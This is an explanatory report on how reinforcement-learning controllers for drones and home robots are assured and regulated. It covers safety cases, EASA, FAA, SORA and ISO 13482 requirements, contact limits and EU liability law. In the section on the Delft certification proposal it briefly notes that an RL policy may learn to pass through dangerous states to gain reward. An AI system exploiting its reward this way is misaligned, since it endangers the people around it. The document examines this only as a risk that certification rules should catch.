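Learning is easier to assure when a separate calculation keeps checking its effects. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone through a canyon while it learned about unknown disturbances. The software updated its disturbance model with the new data and recalculated which states were safe. This kind of guarantee still depends on the model and its error limits being right. For home robots, it would probably be safer to collect experience from the fleet, retrain centrally,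 and test and freeze each new version before release.

### Do safety cases make machines safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors and little more than paperwork. But he concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss.

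According to Hawkins's summary, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She also argues that they often write the safety case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the machine, and treat the document as the goal. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

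Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes this. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms of safety cases, including the idea that developers always write them at the end, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They consider it an open question whether safety cases work.

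Confirmation bias is a particular concern in RL, because the same team may choose the reward, the simulator and the tests. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that their system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find reasons, and then trying to eliminate each one. Developers can also set thresholds for measurable indicators before release, so that later results can prove them wrong. This works only if someone else can see the results and the developers can't quietly change the thresholds.

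Independent review is probably the most important protection, if the reviewers can see the code and delay the release. The AMLAS-RL paper shows why they need the code. Its printed formulas require at least a 60% chance of collision and at most a 10% chance of reaching the goal, and its reward formula adds 10 points for a collision. These are almost certainly misprints, since the reported results make sense only if the collision and goal labels are swapped and the sign of the collision reward is reversed. In the safety case for a real machine, a reviewer would have to check whether the software used the printed formulas or the corrected ones.

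## Rules and standards for drones

Drone developers rarely have to give a regulator a full safety case. In the EU and the United States, regulators require more evidence as the danger to other people increases, and for low-risk flights they require none about the flight software. A company can legally fly a drone with an RL controller in some places without telling the regulator that the controller is a neural network.

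### The EU's three categories

EU Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories.

Flights in the *open* category need no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight, and never fly over a crowd. How close it may come to other people depends mainly on its weight and hardly at all on its controller. For example, the same RAPTOR network in PX4 has flown drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. If these were home-built, the lightest could generally fly in a residential street, but the heaviest would have to stay 150 metres away from residential areas.

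EU rules exclude autonomous flight from the open category, but they define it as flight in which the pilot can't intervene. A learned controller that follows the pilot's stick inputs isn't autonomous in this sense, so it triggers no extra requirement.

The *certified* category covers operations about as risky as crewed aviation, such as carrying passengers or flying a large drone over a crowd. The drone's design needs a certificate, so EASA's restrictions on machine learning are relevant.

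Most commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight belong to the *specific* category. The operator usually needs authorisation from the national aviation authority and supports the application with a SORA assessment, the method whose targets for deaths and collisions appeared earlier. SORA has ten steps, which come down to the following:

1. The operator describes the drone, the flight and the surroundings.
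2. A table gives a ground risk score based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Each extra point represents roughly ten times the risk. Protective measures such as a parachute can lower the score.
3. The type of airspace gives an air risk class from a (almost no other aircraft) to d. The operator can sometimes lower it by avoiding busy places or times. The remaining class determines how well the drone must detect and avoid other aircraft.
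4. A second table combines the two results into a SAIL from I to VI.
5. The operator works out how reliably the drone must stay inside its planned area, which depends on who is outside it.
6. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives for design, maintenance, crew and procedures.

The result for the 2-kilogram inspection drone from the previous section depends heavily on where it flies. The table applies if the drone is less than a metre across and flies no faster than 25 metres per second, and if the city has between 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre.

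| | Fenced solar farm | City street |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk score | 1 | 6 |
| Score with a highly reliable parachute | Not needed | 4 |
| Typical air risk class at low height | b | c |
| SAIL | II | IV (V without the parachute) |

A better parachute would not lower the city flight's SAIL further, because air risk class c alone requires at least SAIL IV. The operator would also have to show that the parachute opens in time, which is difficult from a height of 20 metres.

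None of these steps depends on how the developers made the controller. At SAIL II, the operator needs no specific evidence that the drone's design is reliable. At SAIL V and VI, EASA must certify the design, and the developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could contribute to a severe accident. RL developers can't easily meet that requirement because no published aviation standard explains how to develop software with RL.

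Good design can avoid part of the problem, as the solar farm drone's independent motor cut-off does.

### Part 107 and the proposed Part 108

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most commercial flights with drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The drone must normally stay within sight of a licensed remote pilot and below 400 feet (122 metres). The pilot must be able to direct the drone, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't approve the drone's design for ordinary flights.

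The rules are stricter for flights over people. Drones weighing up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) can qualify for these flights if they have no exposed blades that would cut skin. Heavier drones can qualify if an impact would injure a person less than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy would, or 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) under tighter restrictions on where they fly. A drone can also qualify with a certificate of airworthiness, for which the FAA would examine the design.

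Part 107 has no extra requirements for learned controllers either. This is reasonable for small drones because the weight and injury limits still protect people if the network fails completely. The limits give less protection against a policy that repeatedly flies into someone, because they are defined for a single impact.

The proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which now need individual approval. The main requirements in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) are remote identification, the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft, certification of operators, and procedures for entering airspace. None depends on how developers produced the flight controller. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, so any special tests for learned controllers would probably come from those standards.

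The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026, when AVweb reported that a White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July. The FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December. The FAA published the proposed rule in August 2025, after missing a September 2024 deadline.

One proposed change would make good detection more important by requiring crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones under certain conditions. Their pilots may not see a small drone in time, and a flight controller like Swift's has no information about other aircraft, so a separate system would have to detect the aircraft and redirect the drone.

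### Why ordinary software assurance fits a network badly

Developers of certified aircraft software usually follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test each one. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as the foundation of aviation software certification. The amount of work depends on the software's design assurance level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects.

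Suppose a drone is required to increase its thrust whenever it is below 10 metres and descending faster than 3 metres per second. In ordinary software, a reviewer might find the few lines of code that do this and check that nothing else overrides them. A trained network has no particular weights that correspond to the requirement. All 2,084 parameters of the RAPTOR policy may affect the thrust, and most also affect how the drone turns.

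Structural coverage, the usual check on whether software has been tested thoroughly, also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, and code they missed may reveal a missing test or an unintended function. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input passes through the whole network. A drone policy could therefore pass this check after one hover test, even if it would crash in a gust.

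Engineers can trace and test the program that runs the network with conventional methods, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. This establishes that the drone's computer uses the trained weights correctly, but not that the weights produce safe flight.

Some engineers want to replace line-by-line tracing with broader properties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) suggests using three such properties to assure the learned part of a system and existing standards for the rest. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that the system meets its specification under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond the specified behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

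These properties suit RL better because proofs, flights and monitors can provide evidence for them. Innocuity is the hardest to show because nobody can separate the parts of a network that produce the wanted behaviour from the rest.

### Learning assurance

EASA addresses these problems mainly through *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained network must also meet its requirements, handle new inputs from its operational domain (generalisation) and tolerate disturbances (robustness).

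Conventional aircraft development follows a V. Engineers work down one side from the requirements for the whole system to individual components, then up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA's concept papers add a second V for machine learning, so the process forms a W:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned part from those for the whole aircraft, including its operational domain.
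2. They collect and check the data, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final tests.
3. They train the network and record the settings and software they used.
4. They test the trained network on data it has not seen.
5. They convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the converted network on that computer, then in the complete aircraft, against the original requirements.

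Step 5 matters because developers often train a network on powerful workstations and then run it on a small flight computer with different arithmetic. If developers later change the computer, EASA's guidance also requires a review of which tests to repeat.

Step 4 includes a demand for *quantifiable generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse the network may do on new data than on test data. Take a network that recognises landing pads. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than

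√(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

above the measured one. The bound holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the test images.

The same formula works for an RL policy if each simulated flight counts as one test, but the bound then applies only to further flights in that simulator. The bound would not have accounted for the accelerometer fault that crashed the Delft team's M17.

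*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that statistical tests alone can't meet EASA's objectives and gives this as a reason for the research into formal proofs.

### EASA's documents from 2024 to 2026

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, concentrates on supervised learning. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, though applicants can use it to prepare for approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for the first applications EASA will accept, developers must train the network before use, by supervised learning, and the learned part can't include anything at design assurance level A or B. The supervised-learning requirement alone rules out an RL flight controller.

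EASA published the first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules cover supervised learning and also unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left RL for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

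EASA also sorts AI by its relationship to the human user. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2. A delivery drone flown by an RL policy with almost no supervision would therefore fall outside the proposal because of both its training method and its level of automation.

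On 3 June 2026, EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to RL, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). The agency accepted comments until 12 August.

Extending learning assurance to RL requires changing its steps as well as widening its scope. Step 1 has to set requirements for whole flights, and step 2 has to check the simulator instead of the data. AMLAS-RL, by Imrie and colleagues, covers both changes, but it is academic guidance with no regulatory force. A policy's actions also largely determine which situations it encounters, so a new version can enter states that tests of the old one never reached.

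Issue 03 isn't binding either. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA still hadn't responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. It lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those the rulemaking will affect, so drone companies will probably face some of these demands eventually.

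It is less clear how far they will apply to small drones. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller gives EASA's examples of AI in drones as detecting obstacles on a delivery pad, avoiding other aircraft and managing conflicts in drone airspace. Motor control is not among them. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI.

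### The joint industry standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) are writing a shared standard for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It uses the W-shaped process and is meant to work alongside DO-178C, which would still govern the ordinary software and the code that runs the neural network.

Both regulators accept DO-178C as a way to meet their rules. If they did the same for ED-324, a developer could prepare one set of evidence for Europe and America.

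Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only design assurance levels C and D because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

EUROCAE plans to publish a separate report on RL by 30 June 2027. It will be a gap analysis of where ED-324 doesn't fit RL. Someone will then have to write the missing requirements, so a full industry standard for RL controllers is unlikely before 2028.

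### Guidance first or applications first

EASA is trying to write general guidance before it approves many systems. The FAA prefers to work through individual applications first and develop general guidance from them later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety keeps existing rules wherever they work and starts with low-risk uses.

The best-documented American case is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network instead of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins described the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy its rules. The tool is at design assurance level D because the pilot always makes the decision.

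This is a useful precedent for supervised learning but a weak one for RL. If the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, engineers can measure how far the network departs from it, but an RL flight policy often has no such reference. The tool also only advises a pilot, who can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, whereas a motor command takes effect without anyone having the chance to reject it.

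Supporters of EASA's route can argue that companies know what evidence to collect before they train anything. This matters for RL because a developer who kept no record of the reward or simulator version can't easily reconstruct them two years later. Common guidance also treats applicants alike, which matters because a small drone company may not have the staff to negotiate its own method with a regulator.

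One advantage of the FAA's route is that real projects show which evidence developers can produce. A regulator who writes general rules too early may ask for something impossible or miss the fault that matters most. The FAA's route is also quicker to adapt. In an April 2026 notice, the FAA explained how it would use a new power to waive any regulation for certain drone flights. Unprecedented technology can be enough to make an operation eligible, according to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), although the applicant still has to make a safety case. In its roadmap, the FAA also suggests using uncrewed aircraft to gain early experience.

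EASA has been slow to cover RL. It published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and a draft that includes RL four and a half years later. An FAA agreement may help only the company that negotiated it, so the next applicant may have to start again.

EASA also handles early applications through special conditions for individual projects, so the contrast is not absolute. A deeper disagreement is about what to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA wants evidence about the network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

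The FAA's argument holds for RL in particular, because a careful process can still produce a policy with a dangerous weakness, as the simulated delivery vehicle near the obstacle showed. Only tests on the frozen network can find such a weakness. But one of the FAA's characteristics is how closely the output matches the expected output in the data, and a policy that learned from rewards has no expected outputs to compare against. RL controllers will need evidence from both the development process and tests of the trained network, and those tests will have to judge whole flights instead of checking each output against a correct answer.

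### A proposal for certifying RL

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, Delft University of Technology, 2024) describes what RL-specific rules might look like. Its requirements are meant for airlines and air traffic control, not small drones, but most would apply to any RL controller.

The proposal has four levels, from D for minor consequences to A for catastrophic ones. An application's level depends on how dangerous a failure would be and how much authority the policy has compared with a person. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table shows levels D and A.

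| Subject | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Examples of success in expected cases | For deep RL, use only in state and action combinations already tested |
| Simulated surroundings | A declaration that they are a fair representation | Training in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, with all ranges of disturbance tested |
| Simulated machine | A declaration that it is a fair representation | Training with real data from the machine, and safeguards if its performance changes |
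| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | No forbidden actions or temporarily bad states, plus safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | Tests of a fair number of cases | Tests of the full range and worst cases, plus safeguards that predict danger |
| Retraining | A declaration that existing functions still work | New certification after any change |

The rule on temporarily bad states addresses a risk specific to RL. A policy may learn to pass through a dangerous state to earn a higher reward later, such as by skimming past a gate to save time. Checking only where each flight ends would miss this, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask for an analysis of sequences of actions.

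The Level A rule for deep RL is impractical if "tested" means testing inputs one at a time. Swift's observation has 31 numbers. Ten values of each would give 10³¹ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 300 quadrillion years. Proofs that cover whole ranges of inputs could make the rule workable for small networks.

The proposal also sets no numerical threshold for a "good degree of similarity" between simulator and reality, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a simulator passes. Its six subjects don't include the reward, although a badly chosen reward can produce a dangerous policy even in a perfect simulator. Ribeiro and colleagues call the proposal an initial framework and plan to try it on applications that are nearly ready for use.

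### What applies in December 2026

A developer could also use ASTM F3269-21, the standard for monitors and fallback controllers, which applies whatever method produced the untrusted controller.

| Requirement or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover RL? |
|---|---|---|
| EU open category | In force | Nothing specific to RL |
| EU specific category, with SORA | In force | Nothing specific, but the highest SAILs require a recognised software standard |
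| EU certified category | In force | EASA's limits on early machine learning applications exclude RL |
| US Part 107 | In force | Nothing specific to RL |
| US Part 108 | Proposed, under White House review on 3 December | Nothing specific in its main provisions |
| FAA agreements on individual applications | In use | Possible case by case |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, not binding | Not fully |
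| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, comments closed | No, deferred |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed 12 August | Yes |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in late October, due 31 December | Gap analysis due 30 June 2027 |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Active | Yes, as an untrusted controller under a monitor |
| Delft certification proposal | Academic proposal from 2024 | Yes |

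## Rules and standards for home robots

In the EU and the United States, the maker of a home robot in most cases decides for itself that the robot is safe enough to sell, and relies on technical standards to support that decision. Home robots have no equivalent of the aviation authority that a company usually has to convince before it can fly a drone over a street.

### Laws, standards and the presumption of conformity

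Standards are voluntary, unlike laws, which bind everyone who sells a product. But Carole Franklin, who runs standards development at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification.

The EU's machinery rules set broad goals, such as that a machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and let makers decide how to meet them. A standard becomes *harmonised* when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that follows a harmonised standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. A standard on robot arms, for example, gives no presumption about balance. A maker can choose not to follow the standard, but then has to show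 in some other way that the machine meets each requirement.

Harmonisation can be slow. ISO published its revised standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, in February 2025, but the Commission did not cite them until 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The citation applies under the Machinery Directive, which the new Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. Minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, show that in April the Commission was still preparing its first list of standards for the Regulation.

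### What ISO 13482 asks of a home robot

The main international standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482. The first edition, from ISO (2014), covers three types of personal care robot:

- A *mobile servant robot* travels around and does tasks such as handling objects. A humanoid that tidies toys belongs here.
- A *physical assistant robot* adds to a person's strength or mobility, as an exoskeleton does.
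- A *person carrier robot* transports people.

The standard excludes toys, medical robots, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

The maker starts by listing the hazards, including batteries, sharp shapes, collisions, instability, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. It then removes what it can through design, for example by making an arm lighter. For the hazards that remain, it adds protective measures, such as a speed limit near people. It provides warnings and instructions last, and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

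Some of the hazards that makers must consider could easily arise in a family home. One is a person or animal jumping in front of the robot from the side or from a higher level, as a toddler on a sofa might. Another is a movement that is normal for the robot but unexpected to people, such as Helix 2.5 stepping backwards to fix a fold in a duvet.

Makers can define zones around the robot. When a person enters the outer zone, the robot might slow down or limit its force, and in the inner zone it makes a *protective stop*. By definition, a protective stop must end the motion in an orderly way but need not cut power, so a two-legged robot can keep balancing or sit down.

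The 2014 edition is weakest on numerical limits. ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for collisions, and hoped that later editions might include fuller data for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Until then, a manufacturer has to choose and justify its own limit for how hard a robot may hit a child.

### The revision and Lee's criticism

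The draft second edition (ISO, 2024) covers service robots in homes and businesses. It drops person carriers, expands the part on wearable robots and adds requirements on cybersecurity and the use of lifts. It leaves cleaning robots and lawn mowers to other standards. The draft deals primarily with human safety, whereas the 2014 edition could also be used to protect pets and property.

A binding annex in the draft sets how reliable each safety function must be, based on how severe an injury could be, how probable the dangerous event is and whether the person could avoid it. A falling humanoid could severely injure a toddler, who would have little chance of avoiding it, so the function that prevents the fall should need to be highly reliable.

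In June 2026, ISO listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval. It is unclear whether ISO has published it since. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but it could be using that name before publication to prepare customers for the new standard.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revision. Lee argues that safety depends on how a robot and a person change each other's behaviour. Suppose a robot stops to let an elderly man pass. He hesitates, the robot starts again, and he steps into its path. He could fall even if the robot's speed and stopping distance were both right.

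According to Lee, the standard identifies hazards such as unpredictable movement but has no binding pass criteria or test methods for hazards that come from this kind of interaction. Makers can't solve the problem by narrowing the operational domain, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. Committees also have to decide whose walking speed to treat as normal, and Lee objects that the working groups don't systematically include older adults, although many care robots are for them.

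The draft revision has sections on verification for most of the hazards it covers, and it gives an example of how to measure braking distance, so the criticism goes too far if it means that the revision has no tests. Enforcement is up to governments, since ISO can't order a robot off the market.

But Lee is right about the interaction itself. A braking test with a dummy doesn't show what happens when someone grabs the robot's arm for support. This is a bigger problem for a policy trained in simulation, because the training may never have included anyone who reacted to the robot.

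### Two drafts that leave the gap open

ISO 25785-1 is the standard that deals most directly with robots that fall over without power. ISO defines a robot as having *actively controlled stability* if it needs active control to stay balanced, which covers humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing machines on wheels. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, according to ZDNet Korea, and Franklin expects it to be published around May 2028.

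The document is still a committee draft, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It explicitly excludes household robots and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, even though such a robot may need its own balance controller to stay upright.

ISO 13482 covers instability, so at least one standard applies to home humanoids. Its 2024 draft has separate parts on robots that become unstable while travelling, carrying loads or colliding with something, and another on power failure. But makers of home humanoids still have no standard written around the robot's lack of a passive safe state, and the industrial one is more than a year away. A maker could borrow methods from the industrial standard but would have to redo the risk assessment, because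 a home, unlike a factory, can't keep untrained people away from the robot.

The other draft is IEC 63682, on the safety of robots for household and similar use. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists a version for comment dated 23 January 2026. The draft's title suggests that it could overlap with ISO 13482. If both cover the same humanoid, makers will need to know which takes priority. It is also unclear whether IEC 63682 will address learned controllers.

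### How hard a robot may touch someone

The most developed contact limits are those for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. ISO has moved these limits from a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, into ISO 10218-2. According to IBF Solutions, they distinguish *transient* contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from *quasi-static* contact, in which it clamps the body part against something.

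The limits cover both force and pressure. A push of 100 newtons from a padded hand over 20 square centimetres produces 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through the edge of a plate, over half a square centimetre, produces 200. Both pushes count the same under the force limit, so the pressure limit is needed for anything hard or narrow that the robot carries.

Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit with a simple model that treats the body as a spring. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed the energy of the collision:

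½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(kμ)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is the robot's mass times the person's mass, divided by their sum.

Suppose the limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and a 30-kilogram robot hits an adult whose moving mass is 40 kilograms. The robot's highest permitted speed is then about 0.43 metres per second, less than a third of NEO's listed walking speed.

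The formula plainly gives the wrong result for a toddler. If a 12-kilogram toddler replaces the adult and the other numbers stay the same, the permitted speed rises to 0.6 metres per second, because a light child moves away more easily and the peak force is lower. But a toddler's body probably tolerates much less force than an adult's, and a toddler is easily knocked over. If the child could tolerate only half the force, the limit would be 0.3 metres per second, and the formula would still not account for the fall.

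The basic difficulty with applying workplace limits to home robots is that an employer can assess frail employees and change their tasks, but a home robot may meet a visitor with brittle bones and have no information about the condition. Under the 2024 draft of ISO 13482, makers must also check whether the data in some of the other standards it relies on, including one on how fast people approach machines, suits elderly people and children.

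Contact limits also do little to protect people from a falling humanoid. The weight of the robot lying on someone can press with about 294 newtons, which is more than the limit assumed above for a brief blow.

### When a learned controller becomes a safety function

Machinery standards define a *safety function* as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. They grade its reliability by *performance level* (PL), from a to e. PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 sets PL c as the default for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop. It also sets PL d for the function that limits a robot to its reduced speed, which is at most 0.25 metres per second.

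A learned controller may or may not perform a safety function, depending on the rest of the robot.

| Learned component | Is it probably a safety function? |
|---|---|
| Policy that folds towels, with separate limits on speed and force | No, if the limits protect people whatever the policy commands |
| Policy that keeps a two-legged robot upright | Yes, unless something else prevents a harmful fall |
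| Network that detects people and triggers a stop | Yes |

The second row is the difficult one. If Figure's System 0 fails beside a child, the risk rises immediately, and both editions of ISO 13482 list stability control among the requirements for safety-related control systems. But System 0's developers may not think of it as a protective device, because its purpose is to make the robot walk.

The standard has no separate chapter for neural networks. ISO's clause list for the 2024 draft includes autonomous decisions and actions, which applies to both hand-written programs and RL policies. A maker can therefore use RL for ordinary tasks, as long as it deals with the hazard of a wrong decision.

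Using RL for the safety function itself is much harder, because engineers can't calculate a network's performance level from component failure rates. Demonstrating PL d for a balance policy by operation alone would take the 3 million failure-free hours calculated earlier. For now, it is far easier to assign the safety function to simpler parts, which favours a wheeled base over two legs.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

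The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can still assess most machines themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. One is machinery with built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", use machine learning and ensure safety functions.

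The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". An RL balance policy with frozen weights could fall on either side of the line.

Intertek (2025) takes the broad view that RL counts even if the developer freezes the policy, because the behaviour evolved during training. This reading would require outside assessment of most learned safety functions. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from this.

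On the narrow view, a system evolves by itself only if it keeps changing in use. This view seems closer to the text, since it fits the ordinary meaning of the words better and also fits the Regulation's requirement that makers consider hazards from a machine's intended evolution during its lifetime. But the broad view gives better protection, because the narrow one would let the maker of a humanoid assess its own balance policy.

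The Commission's guidance may eventually settle this. On 5 November 2026, the Machinery Expert Group approved some draft chapters of a guide to the Regulation, but IBF Solutions notes that their content may still change. A maker planning to sell a humanoid in Europe in early 2027 would be wise to ask an assessment body now.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses of AI, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

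The Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should then need only one conformity assessment for the whole machine.

The Omnibus also clarified that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, while software that only adds convenience or automation is not. A balance policy in a 30-kilogram humanoid is very probably a safety component.

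It still might not be high-risk, because the AI Act also requires that the product need an outside assessment under its own safety law. That depends on whether the robot's policy counts as "self-evolving", a term with no official definition. If a frozen policy doesn't count, a home humanoid could avoid both the outside assessment and the high-risk duties.

The deadline for the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements will come at least a year and a half after the regulation starts to apply. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full during that time. A robot that falls on people would violate those requirements whether a neural network or an ordinary program was balancing it.

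### Who pays after an accident

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive treats software as a product, and a maker can be liable for defects that arise from its own updates or from a machine's continued learning.

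A family could hardly find the fault in a neural network's weights, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A maker that kept no record of which network version was running would be in a weak position.

Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit this defence. A company might use it for a rare failure of an RL policy. It would be hard to use for a fall, since every maker of humanoids knows they can fall.

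Liability gives makers a reason to be careful, but it applies after someone is hurt. It also works poorly against a bankrupt company, and bankruptcy is a real possibility for a young robot maker.

### The United States

US law does not generally require consumer products to be approved before sale. A robot's radio needs federal authorisation, but that process covers radio interference, not the risk of the robot falling. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set mandatory rules for a type of product but has written none for humanoid robots.

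A company's main duties begin when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. It must report the defect to the CPSC, generally within 24 hours, and the CPSC can then seek a recall. If a robot's policy is faulty, the company could fix it by sending new weights over the internet, which is quick, but the new weights would also need testing.

Companies can also seek certification to UL 3300, which Intertek describes as a North American requirement for service robots. Federal consumer law doesn't require certification, though a retailer or insurer might. A company can therefore sell a humanoid like NEO in the United States even if no government body has checked how often it falls, and injured customers must rely mostly on state liability law.

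Supporters of this approach can argue that it gets useful products to people sooner and avoids rules that technology soon makes obsolete. It works tolerably for products such as toasters, whose faults engineers have known for a century, but much of the evidence about a humanoid robot's faults comes from the experience of its first customers and their children.

### What applies in December 2026

| Requirement or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover learned control? |
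|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive | In force until 20 January 2027 | Nothing specific |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, for "self-evolving" safety functions; unclear for frozen policies |
| AI Act high-risk duties for machines | To move into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | Yes, if the system counts as high-risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, as software |
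| US consumer product law | In force, with no general approval before sale | Nothing specific |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published, voluntary | Covers wrong decisions by any controller |
| ISO 13482 revision | Final draft in June 2026; publication unclear | Covers autonomous decisions by any controller |
| IEC 63682 | Draft for comment in January 2026 | Unclear |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, expected around May 2028 | Covers robots that balance actively, but not in homes |
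| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (2025) | Published, for industrial robots | Contact limits apply to any controller, but not in homes |
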